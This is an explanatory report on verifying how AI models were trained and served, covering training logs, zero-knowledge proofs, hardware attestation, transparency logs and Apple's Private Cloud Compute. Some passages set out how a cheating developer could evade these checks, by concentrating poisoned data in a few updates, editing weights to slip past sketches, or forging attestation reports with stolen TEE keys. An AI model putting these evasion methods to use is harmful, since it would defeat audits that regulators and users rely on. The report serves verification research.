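The scheme depends on the recording program, which runs on a computer controlled by the trainer suspected of cheating. Liu and Sharma protect its secret keys by putting them inside an obfuscated program, whose code is deliberately hard to understand. They assume that the trainer cannot imitate the program, copy its code for use elsewhere or modify it without invalidating the certificate. Their mathematical guarantee instead assumes a cryptographically secure link, such as a virtual machine that proves its own execution. The measurements are for the obfuscated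 version, so they do not show how much overhead the stronger version would add.

There is little evidence that the obfuscation works. Liu and Sharma gave the software to an agent running the AI model Kimi K3 and asked it to produce a valid but false certificate, and it had not succeeded after eight hours. They did not commission a full security audit. A company with a valuable model to protect could spend months on the same task, with several experts and stronger AI models.

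### How many bad steps a harmful change needs

The formula for sampling a provider's replies also applies to updates. If the recorder replays each update with probability p, and a replay always detects a bad one, the chance of catching at least one of k bad updates is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At p = 0.01, the chance of detection is 1 per cent for one bad update and about 95 per cent (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) for 300.

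A replay may not detect every bad update. Swapping the data in a step normally changes the optimizer's state, which the replay compares in full. But a cheat could edit the weights directly, leave the optimizer's state alone, and design the edit so that the sketch doesn't change. Then only the comparison of one random weight can reveal the edit. If the edit alters a tenth of the weights, a replay has a one in ten chance of detecting it.

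| Bad updates | Chance of detection if every replay notices | Chance if one replay in ten notices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| 10 | 10 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 100 | 63 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 300 | 95 per cent | 26 per cent |
| 1,000 | More than 99.99 per cent | 63 per cent |

The guarantee is even weaker for edits that alter very few weights, but experimental results were more encouraging. Liu and Sharma used optimization to search for changes that the sketch of a model with 100 million weights would miss, and the sketch detected all the changes they tried. In another test, the only changes it missed had almost no effect on the model's outputs.

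The formula also holds only if the trainer cannot start again. The trainer knows at once when a replay has caught a bad update, and could then abandon the run and try another. With 300 bad updates per run, it would take about 20 attempts on average to finish one without being caught. The verifier therefore has to register each attempt before it starts and treat an abandoned run as a failure.

The number of bad updates a cheating trainer needs depends on the trainer's aim. One aim is to poison the model by training it on text that causes harmful behaviour later. Liu and Sharma compared their detection rates with published findings on how much poisoned text such attacks require, and reported near-certain detection of any effective amount. But they spread the bad data evenly over the run in their tests. Suppose an attack takes 250 poisoned documents. The chance of detection is 92 per cent if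 the trainer puts one in each of 250 updates, but 5 per cent if the trainer puts 50 in each of five updates. The concentrated poison might not work as well, though.

A cheat might need only one bad update to switch to the weights of a different model trained in secret, and the formula gives a 99 per cent chance that this update would not be replayed. The certificate contains only hashes of the sketches, so it wouldn't show how far the weights had moved. Proof-of-learning would probably catch the switch because it always replays the largest updates, but a cheat can prepare for that rule if no other updates are replayed. A recorder that replayed both the largest updates and a random sample of the others would be harder to fool.

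## Zero-knowledge proofs of training and of a model's properties

With a training log, outsiders have to trust either an auditor who sees the data or, in Liu and Sharma's scheme, a recording program on the trainer's own computers. A zero-knowledge proof of training would make both unnecessary. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) defined what such a proof should establish.

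The developer publishes a commitment to the dataset, a commitment to the finished model, and the training procedure, including the architecture, the batch size and the number of steps. It then proves in zero knowledge that it has a dataset D and a model M that match the commitments, and that M = Train(D), where Train is the published procedure.

Other proofs can also use these commitments. A customer could later ask for a proof that a reply came from the committed model, and a regulator could ask for a proof about what the committed dataset contains.

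### What the developer must prove about one step

1. **Data selection.** The examples in the batch come from the committed dataset, in the order that the procedure prescribes.
2. **Forward pass.** The current weights give the stated outputs and loss on those examples. This is a proof of inference for the whole batch.
3. **Gradients.** The program worked out correctly how each weight affects the loss. Each product of inputs and weights in the forward pass requires two more products here, one for the gradient of the weights and one to pass the error back to the layer before.
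4. **Update.** The optimizer changed every weight by the right amount.
5. **Continuity.** The next step starts from the new weights.

For example, a model might have a single weight, 2, which it multiplies by the input. For the input 3 it outputs 6, but the desired output is 5, so the error is 1. If the loss is half the square of the error, the gradient is the error times the input, 1·3 = 3. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 2 − 0.1·3 = 1.7, and the model now outputs 5.1. The developer would prove that the pair (3, 5) is in the dataset and that each of these calculations is correct, without revealing the pair or the weights.

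A training step takes about three times as many multiplications as a forward pass. Adam, a widely used optimizer, also needs a square root and a division for every weight. Rounding causes more trouble than it does in inference, because a single update may be tiny. If the proof represents numbers as multiples of 1/16, an update of 0.01 rounds to zero and the weight doesn't change. Training therefore needs a finer scale, which requires larger integers.

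Garg and colleagues built a system for logistic regression, a simple model with one weight for each feature of a record. They used 262,144 records with 1,024 features each. Training took about one second. The proof took about 70 minutes, not counting a preparatory phase that they did not time. Most of the 70 minutes went to checks on the data, and the developer could reuse those checks when training another model. The verifier needed less than half a minute.

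### Folding many steps into one proof

If the developer proved each step separately, the verifier would have to check one proof per step. Kaizen, the system presented in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024), avoids this with recursion, which some proofs of inference also use.

Each new proof covers one more training step and confirms that the previous proof was valid, so it can replace that proof. After 100,000 steps, a single proof covers the whole run and is no larger than the earlier ones.

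*zkLLMPoT* compares the published proof sizes and running times of such systems. For VGG-11, an image classifier with 10.1 million weights, Kaizen's proof is 1.63 megabytes, and a verifier can check it in about an eighth of a second. Generating the proof takes 882 seconds (about 15 minutes) per training step. Recursion does not reduce this work. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out that proving the entire training process takes work proportional to the number of steps.

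A rough calculation suggests that Kaizen is a long way from proving frontier training runs. At 882 seconds per step, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take 2.8 years, even for this small classifier. Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model from Meta, has about 40,000 times as many weights. If proving time grew in proportion, proving the same number of steps would take about 112,000 years. Meta trained the model on 16,384 GPUs. With the work divided perfectly among that many of Kaizen's machines, the proof would still take about seven years.

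This is only an illustration. Frontier training uses much larger batches, which would make the proof slower, but some newer provers are much faster. VeriLoRA needs about 250 seconds per step for a language model with 13 billion weights, but it proves only a type of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. Nobody has proved the full training of a large language model.

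### Checking the result of training on decision trees

For some models, a prover can show that training was correct without repeating it. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) does this for XGBoost, a method that banks and hospitals use on tables of records for tasks such as detecting fraud.

XGBoost builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. A tree sorts records by a series of questions, such as whether a customer's income is above 30,000, and gives each final group a number that raises or lowers the prediction. At every branch, the program compares the possible questions and picks the one that improves the predictions most.

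Repeating this inside a proof would be slow, because the prover would have to divide the records again at every branch without revealing which went where. ZKBoost starts from the finished trees instead. The prover sends every training record through them and notes which group it ends up in. It uses these groups to rebuild the totals that XGBoost used to compare questions, then proves that each question in the trees was the best one available and that each group has the right number. The prover already knows what every tree predicts, so it can handle the trees in parallel.

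The check accepts a set of trees only if training on the committed data would have produced exactly those trees. The check requires an integer version of XGBoost, whose accuracy was within 1 per cent of the standard version's in tests on medical, credit and land-cover data. For random forests, a simpler type of model, the method was 3 to 6 times faster than Sparrow, the closest earlier system. Melissaris and colleagues built a version in which the prover and verifier run the protocol together, so the proof convinces only the verifier who takes part, but the same check could run in a proof system whose proofs anyone can verify.

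Each choice in a decision tree is the best of a limited list of options, which a prover can go through after training. No equivalent check is known for neural networks, because their weights are just the end point of a long series of small training steps.

### A plan for frontier models

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes proving randomly chosen parts of a training run instead of all of it. The proofs would also cover the floating-point arithmetic that the GPUs performed, instead of an integer version of it.

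1. Before training, the developer commits to the procedure, the starting weights and the dataset. The auditor picks some examples at random, and the developer proves one full training step on them.
2. During training, the GPUs hash six tables of numbers in every layer at every step, and the developer publishes the hashes. Devices that the auditor has attached to the network cables hash the messages between machines. Without these devices, the developer could invent consistent hashes for a run that never took place.
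3. Once the record is fixed, the auditor picks a step, a table and some random entries in it.
4. The developer repeats that step and proves that the chosen entries match the published hashes and follow from correct arithmetic.

A virtual machine, similar to Jolt but with special circuits for floating-point operations, would produce the proofs. It would check only the sampled entries, and the GPUs would do the rest of the step outside the proof.

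The auditor would sample 4,605 entries from a table. If 1 per cent of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about one in 10²⁰. But if a table of 2,048 by 16,384 entries has only one wrong entry, the chance of finding it is about one in 7,300.

The plan is better suited to catching large violations, such as a developer using more data or computing power than it declared. If a developer secretly trains on twice as much data as it committed to, about half the steps will contain undeclared examples, and seven random checks will have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one of those steps.

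Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving one full training step for Llama 3.1 405B would take seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000. Proving all 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times the $100 million they assume for the training. They suggest proving ten full steps and doing about 10,000 smaller checks instead, which would cost about $326,000.

Little of this exists yet. To repeat a step exactly, the developer needs the GPUs to add numbers in a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that this slowed the training of a Llama model with 7 billion weights by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent on eight GPUs. Their hashing program added 1.6 to 3.3 per cent, which they hope to halve. The figures for the proofs' overhead are estimates. Nobody has developed an open, verified network device that is fast enough, or a reliable way to match the messages on the cables with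 the tables inside the model.

The gradients are the greatest uncertainty. Nobody has proved the gradient computation in the GPUs' own arithmetic, even for a transformer with a million weights, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol. They expect a working prototype to take about three years, so the "is possible" in their title is a prediction. The first version would leave out mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and training across several data centres, so it would not cover most of today's leading models.

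### Proving a score instead of a history

A developer can avoid the work of proving every training step by proving only how well the finished model does on a test. zkLLMPoT (October 2026) takes this approach, although its name stands for "zero knowledge proof of training".

1. The auditor fixes the type of test and the range of acceptable scores. The developer turns the model's architecture and the scoring rule into a formal description of the computation.
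2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer runs the committed model on the texts and produces a zero-knowledge proof of its score.
5. The auditor checks the proof and accepts if the score is within the range.

The usual score is the loss on the test texts, which is low if the model gives a high probability to the words that come next. In one published experiment, further training on biomedical papers lowered a model's loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. An auditor could set a limit between these values to test whether a developer had adapted its model to medicine.

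The developer has to commit to the model's weights before it sees the texts. If it saw them first, it could train the model on them until it reached an excellent score, and the proof of that score would be valid. If it retrains the model after committing, the new weights will not match the commitment.

The order doesn't help if the developer can guess the texts, for instance because the auditor takes them from a public exam. The auditor also needs new texts for each attempt, because a developer that fails has seen the old ones. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) found that a model can pass a cryptographically sound audit on data its developer knew beforehand and still do badly on new data. Other people can check the finished proof, but they have to trust that the auditor did not reveal the texts early.

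Proving took 41 to 59 seconds on one A100, an older data-centre GPU, for four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Checking a proof took less than half a second, and the proofs for the smaller models were 17 to 20 megabytes. The developer also has to commit to the weights once per model, which takes about 2 to 3.5 minutes for the smaller models and about half an hour for the largest.

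The researchers calculated these times by timing each model's main operations separately, on artificial numbers of the right size, and adding up the results. The times therefore cover only those operations and do not come from one complete proof. Each is for a single text of 512 tokens. At 131 seconds per text, a test with 1,000 such texts would take about a day and a half for the largest model, unless the prover could share some of the work between texts.

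A proof of this kind does not establish how the developer trained the model. The same weights would get the same score even if the developer had used pirated books, copied the weights from a competitor or skipped a promised safety procedure. An unusually low loss on a particular text would suggest that the developer trained on it, but a normal loss would not rule that out. The proof also does not settle whether a good score on a safety test shows that a model is safe.

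### Fairness, privacy and robustness

A developer can prove a property in this way only if someone can write it as a calculation. Luck and colleagues give formal definitions of accuracy and of one kind of fairness. A model is accurate enough if the share of wrong answers on the test data is at most some limit t. It satisfies demographic parity if

|share of group A with a positive decision − share of group B with a positive decision| ≤ t

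Suppose a bank's model approves 60 of 100 applicants in one group and 45 of 100 in another. The difference in approval rates is 0.15, so the bank can prove that the model meets a limit of 0.2 but not a limit of 0.1. To do so, it proves the inference for each applicant in the test, then proves the counts and the comparison with the limit. This test measures demographic parity, which is only one definition of fairness and ignores whether applicants in the two groups were equally likely to repay.

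zkAudit (2024) combines tests like this with a proof of training. As Allen and colleagues describe it, the developer first commits to the data and the weights and proves that training on the data led to the weights. Auditors can then ask for the result of any function of the two, with a proof that it is correct. They could ask about the dataset as well as the model, which a test of the finished model alone does not allow. The proof of training took 328 seconds per step for an image classifier with 3.5 million weights.

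Some properties depend on how a model was trained, so no test of the finished model can establish them. One example is differential privacy, in which the developer adds random noise during training to limit how much any one person's record can affect the model. The developer has to prove that it added the noise. According to the comparison in *zkLLMPoT*, the Confidential-DPproof system took 100 hours to prove this for a logistic regression model with 41,000 weights, and the auditor had to stay online throughout.

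Robustness is harder to state as a test score, because it concerns every possible small change to an input. A model is locally robust at an input x₀ if

classification of x = classification of x₀, for every x within a distance ε of x₀

For example, a model that reads handwritten digits should still read a 7 as a 7 when every pixel becomes slightly lighter or darker. There are far too many possible changes to try one by one.

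Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, prove local robustness with a system called PANDA, which encloses each activation function between two straight lines. For example, if a ReLU's input z is between −1 and 3, its output lies between the lines z and 0.75z + 0.75. Straight-line bounds are easy to carry through the layers, and at the end they give an upper limit on the difference between any other digit's score and the original digit's score. If that limit is below zero, no change to the input within the distance ε can alter the classification.

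The prover does the search for good lines outside the proof, then proves only that the lines enclose the function. Zhong and colleagues show that for some curved activation functions, checking four points is enough to prove this for every point in the range.

On one processor core, PANDA took about four to six minutes to prove robustness at one input for networks with 2.9 million weights. FairProof, an earlier system for a related property, could handle only about 100 weights. PANDA's prototype leaves out the parts of the protocol that hide the weights. Zhong and colleagues expect that including them would slow proving by a small constant factor. The prototype also reveals the network's architecture, and its guarantee applies to an integer version of the model. PANDA may fail to prove robustness at an input where the model is robust, because the straight lines allow for some outputs that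 can never occur.

| What the developer proves | System | Size of the model | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on committed data led to these weights | Kaizen | 10.1 million weights | 882 seconds per step |
| Training included the promised privacy noise | Confidential-DPproof | 41,000 weights | 100 hours |
| The loss on chosen texts is within a set range | zkLLMPoT | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for 512 tokens, main operations only |
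| The loss differs little between two groups | zkLLMPoT | Not tested separately | At least one score for each group |
| No small change to one input alters the answer | PANDA | 2.9 million weights | About 4 to 6 minutes per input |

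## Hardware attestation and public logs of software

Zero-knowledge proofs take far more computing than the work they check. Hardware attestation adds much less, because nobody has to prove the arithmetic. A chip in the server produces a report of which software the machine loaded, and signs it with a key its maker installed. Allen and colleagues put the overhead of running a Llama model on a protected GPU at under 7 per cent for a model with 8 billion weights, and almost none for one with 70 billion. But the public has to trust the chip, its maker and anyone who can open the server.

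### How a chip reports what a machine has loaded

The software runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory so the operating system outside it and the server's administrators cannot read it. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the main versions for servers, protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). Intel's older SGX protects a single program.

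A client, such as a customer's phone, checks a TEE from a distance by remote attestation.

1. During manufacture, the maker gives the chip a secret key and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, fixed code in the chip checks the signature on the next program before running it. That program does the same for the one after it. This is secure boot.
3. Each program also hashes the next one before starting it, and adds the hash, called a measurement, to a protected register.
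4. The client sends a random number that it has never used before.
5. The chip signs a report containing the register's value, the random number and a public key that the TEE has just generated.
6. The client makes three checks, which Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, sets out. The signature must lead through a chain of certificates to the maker, the measurement must match a value that the client trusts, and the random number must be the one it sent.

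The client then encrypts its prompt with the TEE's public key, so that only that TEE can read it. If the report did not contain this key, a dishonest operator could pass on a genuine report from an approved machine but send the prompt to a different machine.

Software can add to the register but cannot overwrite it. Each new value is a hash of the old value and the latest measurement. In a simplified version, the register starts at 0 and each new value is the last two digits of 3x + 7y, where x is the old value and y is the measurement. If the firmware, the operating system and the program that serves the model have measurements of 12, 45 and 71, the register moves to 84, then 67, then 98. If a modified operating system had a measurement of 46, the register would move to 84, then 74, then 19. The client expects 98, so it would not send the prompt. With a real hash function, nobody knows a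 feasible way to find a further measurement that would bring the register back to the expected value.

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) tested such checks on an emulated chip. The checker accepted a fresh report from the expected set-up. It rejected a report with a different model's measurement, an old report sent in answer to a new challenge, and a report paired with a false record of the AI system's actions. The test confirms the protocol's logic but provides no evidence about real hardware.

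An attestation report identifies the model only if the machine measures the weights as well as the code, and Sokolov notes that not all deployments do. The intruder who replaced Prime Intellect's model did not change the serving configuration, so a report that covered only the software might have matched for all 53 hours.

If the three checks pass, the client has evidence that a machine with a genuine key loaded this code. The client still has to trust that the maker certifies only real chips and guards its signing keys, that nobody has extracted the key from this chip, and that nobody has physically tampered with the machine. The code may also have a flaw that lets an attacker in after it loads, and the measurement would still match.

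### Extending the report to GPUs

GPUs do most of the arithmetic for large models, so a report from the main processor alone would leave out most of the computation. Nvidia's H100 GPU has its own keys, which the company fuses into the chip at manufacture. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) states that the H100 also checks the signature on its firmware and produces a report that the main processor's TEE verifies.

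*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on Nvidia's next generation of chips. The hardware encrypts the links between the processor and the GPU and between GPUs. The client checks a report from Intel's TDX together with one from Nvidia's GPU, and the GPU releases the session keys only after the certificates have been validated.

The links between GPUs matter because the largest models do not fit on one GPU. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that protected GPUs could not yet work together on one model. The Blackwell system now allows this, which helps with inference. But a frontier training run uses thousands of GPUs in many machines, and a client would need attestation reports covering all of them and the network between them.

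### From a hash to source code

A measurement is a string of random-looking characters, so the public can't tell from it alone what software a server is running. A customer can only compare it with another string. If the provider supplies both, a match shows only that the server is running what the provider intended, which could be a program that copies every prompt.

The provider can make the string meaningful by publishing the program's source code, the text that programmers write. A compiler turns this text into the file the machine runs. Normally, two people who compile the same source get slightly different files, and so different hashes, because the compiler inserts details such as the date or a folder name. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who compiles the published source gets exactly the same file as the provider and can compare its hash with the one in the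 chip's report.

Large software kits can be built reproducibly. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a test by OPAQUE, a company that runs AI workloads in TEEs, in which two independent builds of its kit produced identical output across 5,948 files.

The customer does not have to compile the software if somebody trustworthy has done so. But somebody must also read and understand the source code, and everyone who compiles it with the same faulty or malicious compiler will get the same bad file. Weights are harder to check because nobody can read them like source code. The nearest equivalent to a reproducible build would be to repeat the whole training run and get identical weights, which researchers have done only for small models.

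### How a public log exposes a special version

Suppose a provider publishes the actual source code for its main service but runs a second version, which copies prompts, on one server. It sends one journalist's requests to that server and gives the journalist's device the second version's hash to check against. Every user's checks succeed, including the journalist's.

A transparency log is meant to prevent this. It is a public list of every approved release, which the operator can add to but not otherwise change. Clients use a server only if its measurement is in the log, so the provider would have to list the special version where anyone might notice it and ask for its code.

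Downloading the whole list for every check would be slow, so logs usually hash the entries in pairs, repeatedly, until a single root remains. This is a Merkle tree, the same structure that hash-based commitments use. For example, a log might contain four releases with hashes of 23, 58, 64 and 27, which it combines using the toy rule from above.

- 23 and 58 give 75, because 3·23 + 7·58 = 475.
- 64 and 27 give 81, because 3·64 + 7·27 = 381.
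- 75 and 81 give 92, because 3·75 + 7·81 = 792.

The root is 92, and the operator signs and publishes it.

An inclusion proof shows that a release is in the log. To check the release with hash 64, a phone needs only two more hashes, 27 and 75. It combines 64 with 27 to get 81, then 75 with 81 to get 92, which matches the published root. The proof grows slowly with the size of the log, reaching 20 hashes for about a million entries.

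A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries. When the log had three releases, its root was 73, computed from 75 and 64 (3·75 + 7·64 = 673). Someone who saved that root asks the operator for a consistency proof between it and the new root, and receives 75, 64 and 27. The first two give the old root, 73, and all three give the new root, 92.

If the operator had meanwhile replaced the second release, changing its hash from 58 to 59, the first pair would give 82 and the new root would be 13. The operator would then have no consistency proof to offer, because starting from 75 gives only the old root and starting from 82 gives only the new one. An operator could easily cheat the toy rule by choosing other numbers, but nobody knows how to do this with a real hash function.

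The operator could still keep two complete logs, one for the journalist and one for everybody else, and each would pass its own inclusion and consistency proofs. People can detect this only by comparing roots. Two different signed roots for the same number of entries prove that the operator cheated. Some logs rely on outside organisations, called witnesses, which sign a new root only if it is consistent with the last one they saw. If a client requires signatures from several witnesses, it is hard for the operator to show that client a separate log.

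A public log lets people inspect releases, but a release can be logged without being vetted. If no expert examines the entries, a harmful version can go unnoticed for years.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has combined hardware attestation and a public software log in a service for ordinary users. Private Cloud Compute (PCC), announced in 2024, handles requests to Apple's AI features that are too demanding for the user's own device. According to Apple's description, reproduced on the German technology site ComputerBase, the device encrypts the key to each request only for servers whose measurements match a release in a public transparency log. The device does this without the user having to do or understand anything. The measurements cover all the code on the server.

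In October 2024, Apple Security Research gave outside experts a security guide, the compiled software, the source code of key components, and a research environment that runs the PCC software on a Mac. Experts can therefore examine the software whose hashes appear in the log. Where Apple has released only the compiled program, they have to analyse machine instructions, which is much slower than reading source code.

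At least one outsider has found a serious flaw. Belfiore (2026), in *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple*, reports that Apple paid the researcher Drinor Selmanaj $150,000 for finding an error in a check that servers run at start-up. The error could let data about users' AI requests leak. Because the flaw was in Apple's own software, a server running that software would still have matched the log.

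The public still has to take several things on trust. In its own data centres, Apple designs the chips, certifies their keys, writes the server software and controls the building. It also writes the phone software that performs the check. Apple commissioned an audit of the system that prepares the servers for use, and its *Management’s Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026) includes Ernst & Young's examination of the company's controls from May 2025 to April 2026. Members of the public cannot repeat that examination, so they have to rely on the auditor.

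In June 2026, Apple Security Research announced that PCC would also run in Google's data centres. Apple Must's *Apple confirms Private Cloud Compute now works on Google’s cloud* quotes Apple's head of security engineering, Ivan Krstić, on PCC's requirements, which have not changed. They include keeping no data after a request, giving staff no privileged access to running servers, and making it impossible to target a particular user. The hardware is different and includes Intel processors that support TDX, Nvidia GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. According to Nvidia, these are Blackwell GPUs and run models that Apple and Google built together.

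No single company controls the whole arrangement, so it is harder for one of them to cheat alone. But an attacker who breaks one company's part may be able to read the prompts even if the other parts are sound. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that the service was still expanding as a preview, and that Apple planned to release an updated security guide and more documentation for researchers later in the year.

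### Other services

Microsoft's Azure also offers attested inference. According to Bicakci, the service runs a language model in a TDX virtual machine and publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, the software and the system prompt (the operator's hidden instructions). Customers can therefore check which model and instructions are in use, whereas Apple's promises for PCC mostly concern privacy.

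Bicakci proposes a similar system for public agencies that use AI to help assess grant applications. Each applicant's file would contain a signed record that links the proposal, the model, the scoring rules and the score. An appeal board could confirm that the agency had applied the same rules to everyone, and the agency could keep the rules from applicants, who might otherwise tailor their proposals to them.

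Google's Private AI Compute is a closer counterpart to PCC. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced that the service would store a user's data on its servers between requests, which Apple's rules for PCC forbid. Stored data complicates attestation because a user who checks the software today also needs assurance that only equally acceptable software will be able to open the data later.

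Most customers of large AI companies cannot check that a TEE produced the replies they receive. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined the services through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sell access to models and found that none offers this check. Amazon and Google already rent out machines with TEEs, so Ansari attributes the gap to commercial decisions rather than missing technology.

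### Attestable Audits

TEEs can also help with safety tests when neither side wants to show its material to the other. A developer may refuse to hand over its weights, while an auditor may worry that the developer will train on the test questions. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a system designed for this situation.

1. If the model is too large, a TEE compresses it and signs a report linking the hashes of the original and the compressed version.
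2. The auditor and the developer each check a fresh TEE, then send it the encrypted test and the encrypted weights. The TEE runs the test and releases only the overall score, with a report that links the score to the hashes of the model and the test. The report goes into a public transparency log.
3. When a customer sends a prompt, a TEE loads the model and checks its hash against the log. The customer receives the reply with a report that links the model, the prompt, the reply and the test score.

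In zkLLMPoT, the developer sees the test texts, so the auditor needs new ones for every attempt. Here the questions stay inside the TEE, so the auditor can reuse them. The public learns only the model's hash, the test's hash and the score. Because the test is secret, people have to trust that the auditor and the regulator agreed on a sensible one beforehand.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a type of TEE without GPU support. It ran Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, on 500 prompts from each of three tests, which covered exam questions, summaries, and replies to toxic messages. The GPU used for comparison ran the uncompressed model.

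| | TEE, 4 processor cores | No TEE, 4 processor cores | No TEE, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Exam questions answered correctly | 51.4 per cent | 52.6 per cent | 58.9 per cent |
| Toxic replies | 2.4 per cent | 2.0 per cent | 2.6 per cent |

The TEE slowed the model by only about a tenth, but it roughly doubled the cost because it required renting a larger machine. The lack of a GPU had a much larger effect. At 1.84 tokens a second, 500 replies of 100 tokens each would take seven and a half hours. Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but according to the measurements in the table, that ratio is for processors without a TEE. With the TEE, the cost was about 48 times as high as with a GPU.

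Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on protected GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as five times, and judging by the figures from Allen and colleagues, it could be far lower. The drop in exam results matters more for a safety audit, because the compressed model behaves differently from the original. The TEE's report proves that the compressed model came from the original, but not that a score for one is valid for the other.

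Everyone who relies on the prototype has to trust Amazon, which both makes the TEE and runs the data centre. The same audit could run on TEEs from several makers. A false score would then deceive someone who checks every report only if every TEE produced it, but a leak from any one of them would expose the weights and the questions.

### How ready the hardware is for regulators

Ansari's two 2026 papers rate different uses of TEEs on a four-point scale, from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The September paper rates attested inference as "near-term", meaning it needs two or three years of integration work. The April paper gives a worse rating, "requires R&D", to TEEs that would let a regulator verify what AI chips are doing, for instance whether a developer used a prohibited dataset or exceeded a limit on computing power.

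Most of the difference comes from who might try to defeat the hardware. A company that sells attested inference usually wants the system to work, but a regulator or treaty inspector has to consider that the chip's owner may want to defeat it. In the September paper, Ansari reviews twenty mechanisms, including attestation, and concludes that none is adequate against a state that has strong technical capabilities and runs the AI system itself.

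These ratings are largely one researcher's judgement. A second person independently rated seven of the twenty mechanisms in the September paper, agreeing on five and differing by one point on the other two.

### Forged reports

In autumn 2025, two research teams published three attacks on the TEEs in Intel and AMD servers. Each requires access to the inside of the machine, but not an expensive laboratory.

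| Attack | Hardware | Cost of equipment | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Older Intel and AMD servers | Under €50 | Extracted protected data |
| WireTap | Older Intel servers | About $1,000 | Stole a key that signs reports, which allows forgery |
| TEE.fail | Current Intel and AMD servers | Under $1,000 | Forged Intel reports, passed Nvidia's attestation without protection, and extracted keys from an AMD TEE |

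The university KU Leuven, whose researchers developed the Battering RAM attack with colleagues in Birmingham, warned that data-centre maintenance staff could carry it out without leaving a trace. The figures for WireTap come from eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*.

The most damaging attack on attestation was *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), which obtained a signing key from an Intel server that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. With that key, the researchers could sign a false report about any software, on any machine. They also passed off an Nvidia report from a different computer as their own, and ran AI workloads that appeared protected but were not. They did not need to break the GPU. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* explains that Nvidia's system relies on the processor's TEE, so a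 forged processor report also undermines the GPU's report.

The chip makers did not dispute the findings. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) restated the company's position that the product is not meant to prevent physical attacks of this type. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) took the same position and added that AMD planned no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it could not repair existing processors with an update.

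Allen and colleagues explain that makers accepted this weakness to physical attack to keep the overhead very low. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that SGX on personal computers resisted this class of attack but has been withdrawn from sale, partly because of its performance. The paper concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic as of 2026.

Some attacks do not require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) showed that an attacker could use software alone to extract the secret behind the signing keys of an older generation of AMD server chips.

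### When the owner is the suspect

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected to the makers' position, arguing that physical access is exactly what TEEs should protect against. Whether that is right depends on who is using the TEE and why. A hospital that rents a server may fear hackers and other tenants but reasonably trust the cloud company to keep the server physically secure. A TEE gives that hospital real protection even if someone with physical access could defeat it.

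An AI developer that makes claims about machines in its own data centre has the physical access needed for TEE.fail. According to Schneier, the attack takes about three minutes and also requires control of the server's operating system, which the developer has too. The equipment costs less than $1,000, while the claim could affect a product worth billions. The developer would have to succeed only once, because one stolen key can sign any number of false reports. Random checks would not help, since every forged report would pass. The chip's maker can cancel a stolen key only after learning of the theft, and Pogorelec points out that a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from the chip or from someone who stole the key.

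The remedies under discussion all involve someone vouching for the machine's location. Chuang and colleagues describe services that now check whether a chip is in a secure cloud data centre, or accept only specific chips known to be in safe locations. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation should endorse the individual machine. These measures make sense when a developer rents servers from an independent cloud company, because the developer would need that company's help to cheat. They offer little when the developer and the cloud company are the same firm, as when Google runs its own models on its own servers.

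Sokolov compares attestation to an aircraft's flight recorder, which the manufacturer seals and an independent investigator opens. An AI developer's server also has its maker's seal, but it stays in the developer's custody. Ansari suggests that international agreements aim for hardware that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, rather than hardware that nobody can tamper with. Existing servers don't meet even that standard if the Leuven researchers are right that their attack leaves no trace. Inspectors would have to add their own seals or cameras and visit often enough to check them.

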